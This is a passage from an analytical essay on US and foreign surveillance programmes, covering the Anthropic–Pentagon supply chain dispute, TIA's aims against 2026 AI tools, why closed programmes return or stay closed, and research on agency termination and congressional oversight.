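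The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the label on 25 September by two votes to one, under a 2018 supply chain law. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, explains that the majority thought the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not because of the company's opinions. The two courts disagreed about the government's motive, although their rulings concern different laws.

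On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed as ongoing in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought a rehearing was likely because the court had reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018.

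A victory for Anthropic might not restore the contract's limits in practice. Constantin (2026) reports in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* that by September the Pentagon had moved 90 per cent of its classified AI work away from Anthropic. A supplier's refusal is a much weaker check than a funding ban, because the government can go to a competitor, whereas the 2003 law on TIA applied to every contractor.

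### TIA's aims and the technology of 2026

Companies now sell much of what Poindexter's office hoped to invent. The table compares the office's main technical aims with the tools available in 2026 and with what the public knows about government use of them.

| TIA's aim | Position in 2003 | Available in 2026 | Documented government use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to many kinds of records | Genisys was in its first year | Brokers sell location, browsing and financial data, and platforms such as Palantir's Gotham combine it | Military, intelligence and immigration agencies buy the data and use such platforms |
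| Translation | Several research projects | Language models translate directly | The military uses language models for intelligence analysis, but the public has few details about translation |
| Linking identities | Researchers were trying to extract relationships from text | Language models can match an anonymous account to a named person from what they wrote | ICE has linked records that share a name or number; no known use of matching by writing |
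| Summarising evidence | Genoa II was in its first year | Language models summarise large collections of documents | Claude has supported intelligence analysis and operational planning |
| Pattern-based search | DARPA tested it on invented people | Analysts can put questions in plain language to unsorted records | Border Patrol flags drivers by their routes; no known search of the whole population for terrorists |

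The biggest technical change is that data needs less preparation. Older systems mostly joined records that shared a name or telephone number, and analysts had to sort information into categories first. A language model can read reports, transcripts and posts as they are. Just Security cites studies in which such models matched pseudonymous accounts to LinkedIn profiles and identified some of the people in interviews that researchers had anonymised.

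AI also removes a practical protection against surveillance by reducing the labour needed to analyse data. Ball (2026), in *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*, argues that the NSA of Snowden's time collected far more than it could examine. Guariglia makes a similar point about police, who once needed many hours to follow one person and could not reconstruct where that person had been the year before.

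The clearest documented case of pattern-based search is Border Patrol's monitoring of drivers. The Associated Press reported in November 2025 that Border Patrol was using licence-plate cameras across the country and an algorithm to flag cars whose routes looked suspicious. Agents could then ask local police to stop the driver for a minor traffic offence. Unlike DARPA's experiments, this search covered real people. Border Patrol was looking mainly for smugglers, who are far more common than terrorists.

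Other uses are so far only feared. Guariglia warns that a language model could infer that someone belongs to a mosque from website visits, social media activity and a phone's location during prayers. A Just Security article gives the hypothetical example of an analyst asking who in a dataset holds "unAmerican" views or is likely to join a protest against ICE. Ball describes a government that identifies protest organisers from bought data and sends AI-run fake accounts into their private chat groups. He calls this hypothetical but argues that all the necessary technology is already in use.

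The US military has monitored Americans for their politics before. During the Vietnam War, the Army used about 1,500 agents to monitor civil rights and anti-war groups, and kept files on at least 100,000 Americans. But there is no public evidence that the Pentagon has used a language model on bought data to find Americans by their political views.

### Rare targets and common ones

Better software makes fewer mistakes per person, but terrorists remain rare. In the earlier calculation for TIA, even a test that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of innocent people produced millions of false alarms across the country.

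The best reply is that AI can now check those millions of people at little cost, which no team of investigators could do. As with TIA's staged searches, these checks would help only if they used new evidence. A phone that spent the night at a suspect's address may belong to a lodger, and an AI summary of the lodger's movements adds no evidence against them.

Developers still have few real plots to test such a system on, and the model's own confidence is a poor substitute for testing. Just Security cites a study of five language models that overestimated the chance that their answers were correct by 20 to 60 per cent. Analysts may trust the result anyway, particularly if they expect more blame for ignoring a real threat than for pursuing a false one. A person wrongly flagged might have an immigration application refused or be put on a watch list that is almost impossible to challenge.

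Software that is nearly useless for finding attackers could be quite good at finding political opponents, because there are far more of them to find. Suppose, with invented numbers, that software searches a city of a million people, finds 90 per cent of those it is looking for and wrongly flags 5 per cent of everyone else. If ten residents are planning an attack, it flags nine of them and about 50,000 innocent people. If 100,000 residents oppose the government's immigration policy, it flags 90,000 of them and 45,000 others, so two out of three flags are correct.

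## Programmes that stayed closed, and research on why others return

Programmes that return after a public outcry attract far more attention than those that stay closed. A reporter who finds TIA's prototype running under another name has news to publish, but few editors want an article saying that a closed programme is still closed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that governments close 100 surveillance programmes after protests and later revive ten. If newspapers report all ten revivals but mention only five of the other 90 programmes, readers will know of 15 and conclude that two-thirds came back, when only a tenth did.

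Secrecy can make revivals look rarer than they are, because an agency may revive a programme without outsiders finding out. Calculating a reliable revival rate would require a complete list of programmes from a single date, such as the 199 data-mining projects that GAO counted in 2004, and the later history of each. Most well-known cases cannot supply that rate, because they became known when people protested against them or exposed their survival. Closures that seem to have held can at least show what makes a closure last.

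### Operation TIPS

In 2002 the Bush administration planned the Terrorism Information and Prevention System, or Operation TIPS, in which ordinary workers would report suspicious activity to the government. It was due to start that August with a million workers in ten cities. The programme's website implied that these would include cable installers and telephone repairers, who see inside people's homes. Newspapers compared the plan to the Stasi, East Germany's secret police. The Postal Service decided not to take part, partly because letter carriers might be in danger if people thought they worked for the police.

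Dick Armey, the House majority leader, put a ban on Operation TIPS into the homeland security bill, which became law that November. The ban stopped the programme before it had any staff or data to pass on, but it did not mention similar schemes.

Nobody has revived the plan for a million informants, but governments rebuilt part of its function with trained staff. By 2008, according to The Denver Post, Colorado had trained 181 "terrorism liaison officers", including police officers, paramedics, firefighters, and utility and railway workers, to report possible signs of terrorism. Six other states and the District of Columbia had similar officers. A national scheme for sharing reports of suspicious activity also developed, using eGuardian, the FBI system that the Pentagon adopted after closing TALON.

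### New York's mapping of Muslim communities

After the September 11 attacks, the New York police set up a Demographics Unit to record where Muslims lived, shopped, ate and prayed. The Associated Press exposed it in 2011. The following year the department's intelligence chief testified that he could not recall the unit's reports producing a lead. The police closed the unit in April 2014, a few months after a new mayor took office, and in a 2018 settlement the city agreed not to monitor people based on their religion.

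The unit had achieved little and lost its political protection, so the police gave up little by closing it. No replacement is publicly known. The department kept its informants and its other powers to investigate people in the same communities.

### City councils and cameras

Oakland, California, planned a Domain Awareness Center that would combine surveillance systems from its port and the rest of the city. In March 2014, after months of protest, the city council limited the centre to the port's systems. ACLU of Northern California's *Unchecked Mass Surveillance of the Entire City of Oakland is Not OK* praised the council for not treating a federal grant as reason enough to approve a project.

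The council narrowed the centre's scope but did not close the centre. The resolution in Oakland City Council's *Affirming the Right to Privacy* (2015) set rules for using, keeping and sharing the data, required audits, and authorised the centre to start work. City staff also recommended a permanent nine-member privacy commission to replace the temporary committee that the 2014 vote created.

City-wide surveillance continued in another form. In December 2025 Oakland's council voted 7–1 to keep a network of nearly 300 cameras that track vehicles, under a $2.25 million contract with the company Flock. According to Oakland Review of Books' *What's with Oakland's Flock contract?* (2026), the city had still not completed the contract eight months later. The cameras can show where a driver has been in the city, though they do not recreate the centre that Oakland rejected.

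San Diego has twice adopted surveillance cameras and then moved to drop them. *The Flock fight was not a one-off* (PANA, 2026), a reposted San Diego Union-Tribune article, says the city agreed about a decade ago to spend $30 million on streetlights with cameras and sensors, and that public opposition later ended the project. The city then used Flock's cameras until the council voted 7–0 on 16 November 2026 to break with the company. *San Diego City Council Cans Surveillance Cams* (McWhinney, 2026) reports that some of those who came to speak were dressed as film characters.

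Other cities are reconsidering too. KQED's *As Bay Area Cities Break Up With Flock, Pushback to Surveillance Mounts* notes that San Francisco's contract is up for renewal in February 2027. A city council can act much faster than Congress, but a later council can buy a different system just as quickly.

### Baltimore's surveillance planes

Baltimore police first tested surveillance planes in 2016 with money from two Texas philanthropists. Residents and senior city officials did not know about the trial, according to AP's *Baltimore to Expunge Records from Spy Plane*. The police did not need to ask the city for money, so officials had no chance to object through the budget process.

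A second trial in 2020 was public, though donors again paid for it. The Baltimore Police Department's *New Technology Initiatives* (2021) describes planes filming more than 90 per cent of the city for about 40 hours a week. Each person appeared as a dot too small to show clothing or a face, but analysts could follow it to and from the scene of a shooting. Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle, a local activist group, sued eight days after the city approved the contract, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department*.

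Baltimore's trial of surveillance planes ended in October 2020, and the city did not renew it. The police then deleted most of the data and argued that a federal appeals court had nothing left to decide. The court still ruled against the programme in June 2021, by a vote of 8–7 according to Baltimore Magazine's *Federal Court Rules Baltimore “Spy Plane” Unconstitutional*. According to the summary in Justia's *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* (2021), the court rejected the police's argument because they had kept the images that had proved useful. The court also found that the images let police reconstruct people's movements, so using them without a warrant was unconstitutional.

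A settlement in February 2022 made the closure more secure. It bars the city from starting a similar programme and limits police access to the remaining data, according to the ACLU's *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department*. The US District Court for the District of Maryland's *Order for Expungement of Records* (2022) takes effect only when every prosecution that relied on the programme is over, including any direct appeal. This delay protects defendants, who may need the images to challenge the evidence against them.

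Baltimore has since bought other surveillance equipment. In May 2026 the city was about to approve a ten-year, $153 million contract with Axon, which makes police cameras and Tasers (Reutter, 2026, *Baltimore to spend a record amount on new police technology*). Public records show that the police bought more than 200 of Axon's licence-plate readers (Eberhart, 2026, *Baltimore Police add 200 Axon license plate cameras*). These readers identify cars, which the planes could not, but only where a camera stands. The purchase is poor evidence that the city replaced the planes, because Baltimore already had plate readers when the planes were flying.

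Reutter also described an Axon service that sends drones to a scene before officers arrive. The police department's list, updated in August 2026, instead gives the uses for drones as crime scenes and high-risk SWAT operations, neither of which resembles filming a whole city. According to the list, the Axon contract includes drone software in case the department chooses Axon's aircraft.

### The reforms of the 1970s

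The most ambitious American attempt to stop illegal surveillance followed the exposure of several secret programmes. The NSA collected private telegrams without warrants under SHAMROCK, and the FBI infiltrated and disrupted civil rights and anti-war groups under COINTELPRO. The CIA spied on as many as 10,000 Americans under Operation CHAOS, according to congressional testimony by Hamadanchy (2026), a lawyer for the ACLU.

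Exposure, or the threat of it, stopped COINTELPRO and SHAMROCK before Congress passed any law against them. The FBI formally ended COINTELPRO in 1971, after burglars stole files from one of its offices and sent them to newspapers. The NSA ended SHAMROCK in May 1975, as a Senate investigation was beginning.

The Senate had voted 82–4 that January to set up the investigating committee, led by Frank Church of Idaho. The committee interviewed 800 witnesses in 16 months, and members of both parties supported all 14 of its reports. Until then, Congress had generally trusted the intelligence agencies to regulate themselves, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight of Intelligence*. The House and Senate then created permanent intelligence committees, and in 1978 Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act.

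These reforms were meant to prevent such programmes from returning. They appear to have kept the NSA from collecting Americans' communications in bulk inside the country for about 26 years, until President Bush authorised it to do so in October 2001. He did not first ask Congress to repeal the 1978 law. Hamadanchy argues that the intelligence committees had become protective of secret programmes and that the 1970s rules were inadequate for digital surveillance. His organisation has campaigned against such programmes for decades, but the NSA's history supports him on one point, since some members of Congress knew about Bush's programme and it continued anyway.

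| Programme | What closed it | What returned or remained |
|---|---|---|
| Operation TIPS | A statute, before the programme began | Reporting by trained liaison officers |
| New York's Demographics Unit | The police, after exposure and a change of mayor; later a settlement | No known replacement, though police kept other powers |
| Oakland's city-wide centre | A council vote | A centre for the port, and nearly 300 vehicle-tracking cameras |
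| San Diego's streetlight cameras | Public opposition | Flock cameras, until the council's vote in November 2026 |
| Baltimore's planes | The end of a trial, then a court ruling and settlement | No known flights since 2020 |
| SHAMROCK | The NSA, during a Senate investigation; a statute followed | Bulk collection under presidential orders from October 2001 |
| COINTELPRO | The FBI, after the theft of its files | No known programme of the same kind, though the FBI has searched for protesters' messages |

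The NSA's domestic phone-record collection, which stopped in 2019, and Britain's identity register also appear to have ended. In both cases, as in New York, officials had little use for the programme they were giving up.

### How often governments abolish agencies

Political scientists have studied agencies far more than individual programmes. Herbert Kaufman's 1976 work popularised the idea that government agencies almost never die. *The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis, 2002) reports that Kaufman found only 27 of 421 agencies had been abolished, but that his sample left out any agency created after 1923 and abolished before 1973. It therefore missed many of the agencies most likely to have died young.

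Lewis used the federal government's manual to list 426 agencies created between 1946 and 1997, of which 251 had been abolished by the end of the period. He gives this as 62 per cent, but 251 out of 426 is 59 per cent.

He then estimated how different conditions changed an agency's risk of abolition in a given year. The risk was about 67 per cent higher under a president from a different party than the president in office when the agency began. It was roughly twice as high when one party controlled both the presidency and Congress. Agencies created by statute were about half as likely to be abolished as those created by executive action.

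In Britain, too, ministers have tended to abolish agencies that earlier ministers created, especially those that attracted media attention. They were no more likely to abolish agencies that missed their performance targets. The identity register fits this pattern, since a new government abolished it, but TIA does not, because George W. Bush was president both when Poindexter's office opened and when Congress closed it.

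Lewis's results are less encouraging for opponents of surveillance than the headline figure suggests, because they show that agencies often close but not how often their work stops. He counted an agency as abolished if it lost its name, location and original role, even if staff and some of its work continued elsewhere. He also observed that an abolished agency's work usually goes to another agency. Greasley and Hanretty (2016) likewise distinguish between ending an agency and ending its policy. Lewis left out small programmes and offices, which include most surveillance projects.

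### The Snowden paradox

Exposure can also lead a government to legalise what it was doing in secret. In *Intelligence Reform and the Snowden Paradox*, Tréguer (2017) argues that this happened in France, drawing on official documents, press investigations and his own experience among campaign groups.

In January 2008 President Nicolas Sarkozy secretly approved €700 million and more than 600 new staff for France's foreign intelligence service to expand its interception of internet traffic. The apparent legal basis was a 1991 clause on wireless transmissions, which Parliament had written with telephones and satellites in mind. Officials later called the surveillance "a-legal", meaning that it was neither clearly legal nor clearly illegal. Tréguer considers it illegal, because European human rights law requires a clear public basis for such intrusion.

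Snowden's disclosures made a court challenge to the practice more likely, which gave French officials a stronger reason to legalise it. But the disclosures also mobilised opponents, which made a new law politically dangerous. The government waited until after the January 2015 terrorist attacks in Paris, then sent a bill through Parliament under a fast-track procedure. The National Assembly passed it in June by 438 votes to 86.

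The Intelligence Act authorised the interception that had begun in 2008. It also allowed "black boxes", devices that scan internet traffic for patterns that might indicate terrorism. Tréguer calls the outcome a paradox because a scandal about mass surveillance ended with clear laws permitting it.

His own evidence suggests that Snowden was not the original cause. The French government had announced in July 2008 that intelligence agencies needed a new legal framework, mainly because it feared losing in the European Court of Human Rights. That autumn, an outcry over EDVIGE, a planned intelligence database, apparently made ministers put the idea aside. A parliamentary report revived it two weeks before the first Snowden story, and the outcry that followed the story strengthened the case for legalisation.

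Tréguer also acknowledges that opponents won significant safeguards in the 2015 act and blocked amendments that would have given the agencies more freedom. He sees similar patterns in Britain, Germany and the Netherlands, but he discusses them only briefly and calls for detailed comparisons. Evidence from one country is not enough to establish whether scandals usually lead to legalisation.

### Why Congress watches intelligence agencies weakly

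In *The Roots of Weak Congressional Intelligence Oversight*, Zegart blames elections for much of the weakness of American oversight. She interviewed more than 80 current and former intelligence officials, members of Congress and staff, and compared the intelligence committees' work with that of other committees.

In 2005 the House Intelligence Committee held 23 hearings, counting secret ones, while the Foreign Affairs Committee held 104. From 1985 to 2005 the Senate Intelligence Committee considered an average of six bills a year, compared with 241 for the Commerce Committee. Zegart accepts that these figures measure activity rather than quality, and a private phone call from a committee's staff can sometimes change an agency's plans. But nearly everyone she interviewed thought oversight was poor and getting worse.

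Members of Congress have little to gain from intelligence work, because voters rarely notice it and members cannot talk about most of what they learn. A senator from Iowa has to understand farming to be re-elected, but no state depends on intelligence in the same way. Only two of the 535 members of the 2009–2010 Congress had ever worked for an intelligence agency.

Committee rules made the problem worse. The House limited members of its intelligence committee to four terms, and the Senate had a similar limit until 2005. One former chairman told Zegart that learning the basics took about half of a senator's eight years on the committee. Wyden joined the Senate committee in 2001 and, under the old rule, would have had to leave long before he questioned the government about Hemisphere.

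Other research suggests that Congress can restrain secret activity when it pays attention. *Tip-Toeing through the Tulips with Congress* uses the Congressional Record, statistical models and case studies to examine covert American attempts to overthrow foreign governments during the Cold War. It concludes that congressional attention made presidents more reluctant to use such operations, whatever the formal rules. This finding is compatible with Zegart's explanation of why Congress usually pays little attention. However, surveillance may be harder to restrain than a coup because it can continue unnoticed for years.

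### Six explanations for why programmes return

Scholars and campaigners offer several explanations for why surveillance returns. Each predicts something different about which programmes will come back, and when.

| Explanation | What it predicts | A case that fits | A case that does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agencies still want the information | Programmes with many users return; little-used ones do not | British police kept access to communications records | Baltimore's planes, which police tried twice, have not returned |
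| Contractors want the work | The same company finds a new government customer | AT&T's phone-record searches moved to ICE | Baltimore's aircraft contractor lost the work there |
| Secrecy hides the survival | Classified programmes survive more often than public ones | TIA's prototype moved to ARDA | Risk ratings for airline passengers returned publicly |
| The ban was too narrow | Similar work appears just outside its wording | Liaison officers followed Operation TIPS | Britain has not rebuilt its identity register, although no law forbids a new one |
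| Technology became cheaper | A different system does the job after some years | ICE bought licence-plate data from a company | TIA's prototype moved too soon for this to explain it |
| The security need is real | Programmes return after attacks, and evaluations find results | France passed its law after the Paris attacks | The NSA's bulk phone records were renewed for years with almost no results |

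Timing helps to separate these explanations. If the same contractor resumes work within months, as happened with TIA's prototype, continuing demand or the contractor's interests are more likely causes than new technology. If several years pass and the supplier is new, new technology is the more likely cause. A programme that returns immediately after an attack may reflect a real need, but an attack also makes it easier for officials to get powers they already wanted. France, for example, had started its interception programme seven years before terrorists attacked Paris.

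Zegart found that secrecy limits contractors' influence, because a company can lobby openly for a fighter plane but not for a classified satellite. Secrecy therefore makes a public campaign less likely, but a contractor can still quietly offer an existing tool to another agency.

Cheaper technology can also spread surveillance to places that never cancelled a programme. Lipton (2026), in *Hundreds of Drone-as-First-Responder Programs Could Soon Be Launched Across the Country*, reports that hundreds of American police departments have met a requirement for programmes that send drones to emergencies. A ban on one system, or in one city, can do little about a change on this scale.

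The claim of real security need is the hardest to test. Schneier and Cohn argue that the government has never published a full account of what mass surveillance costs and achieves, or shown that this surveillance prevented attacks that other methods would have missed. Secrecy could hide successes as well as failures, but officials have had strong reasons to reveal successes whenever Congress threatened to end a programme.

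### When a move can be an improvement

Defenders of these programmes argue that a tool's survival does not always mean oversight has failed. If people object to how an agency uses a tool and the government moves it to another agency with stricter rules, Congress may have achieved what it wanted. The Pentagon's threat reporting, for example, moved from TALON to an FBI system with better protection for free speech. Defenders add that closing a tool altogether would end any legitimate use of it.

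France's oversight commission, the CNCTR, makes a similar case for legalisation. In a review of its first ten years, it wrote that the law had brought structured internal and external control to techniques that previously lacked it. The commission is part of the system it was assessing, and when Parliament created it in 2015, the prime minister could overrule its opinions. Still, a public law gives judges and inspectors a standard for assessing an agency's conduct, and France had no such standard for the interception it began in 2008.

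This defence depends on the new rules being stricter in practice. It is fairly persuasive for Oakland's centre, which lost its city-wide systems and gained audits and limits on keeping data. It is much weaker for TIA, because work on the search software continued after the research on protecting privacy ended.
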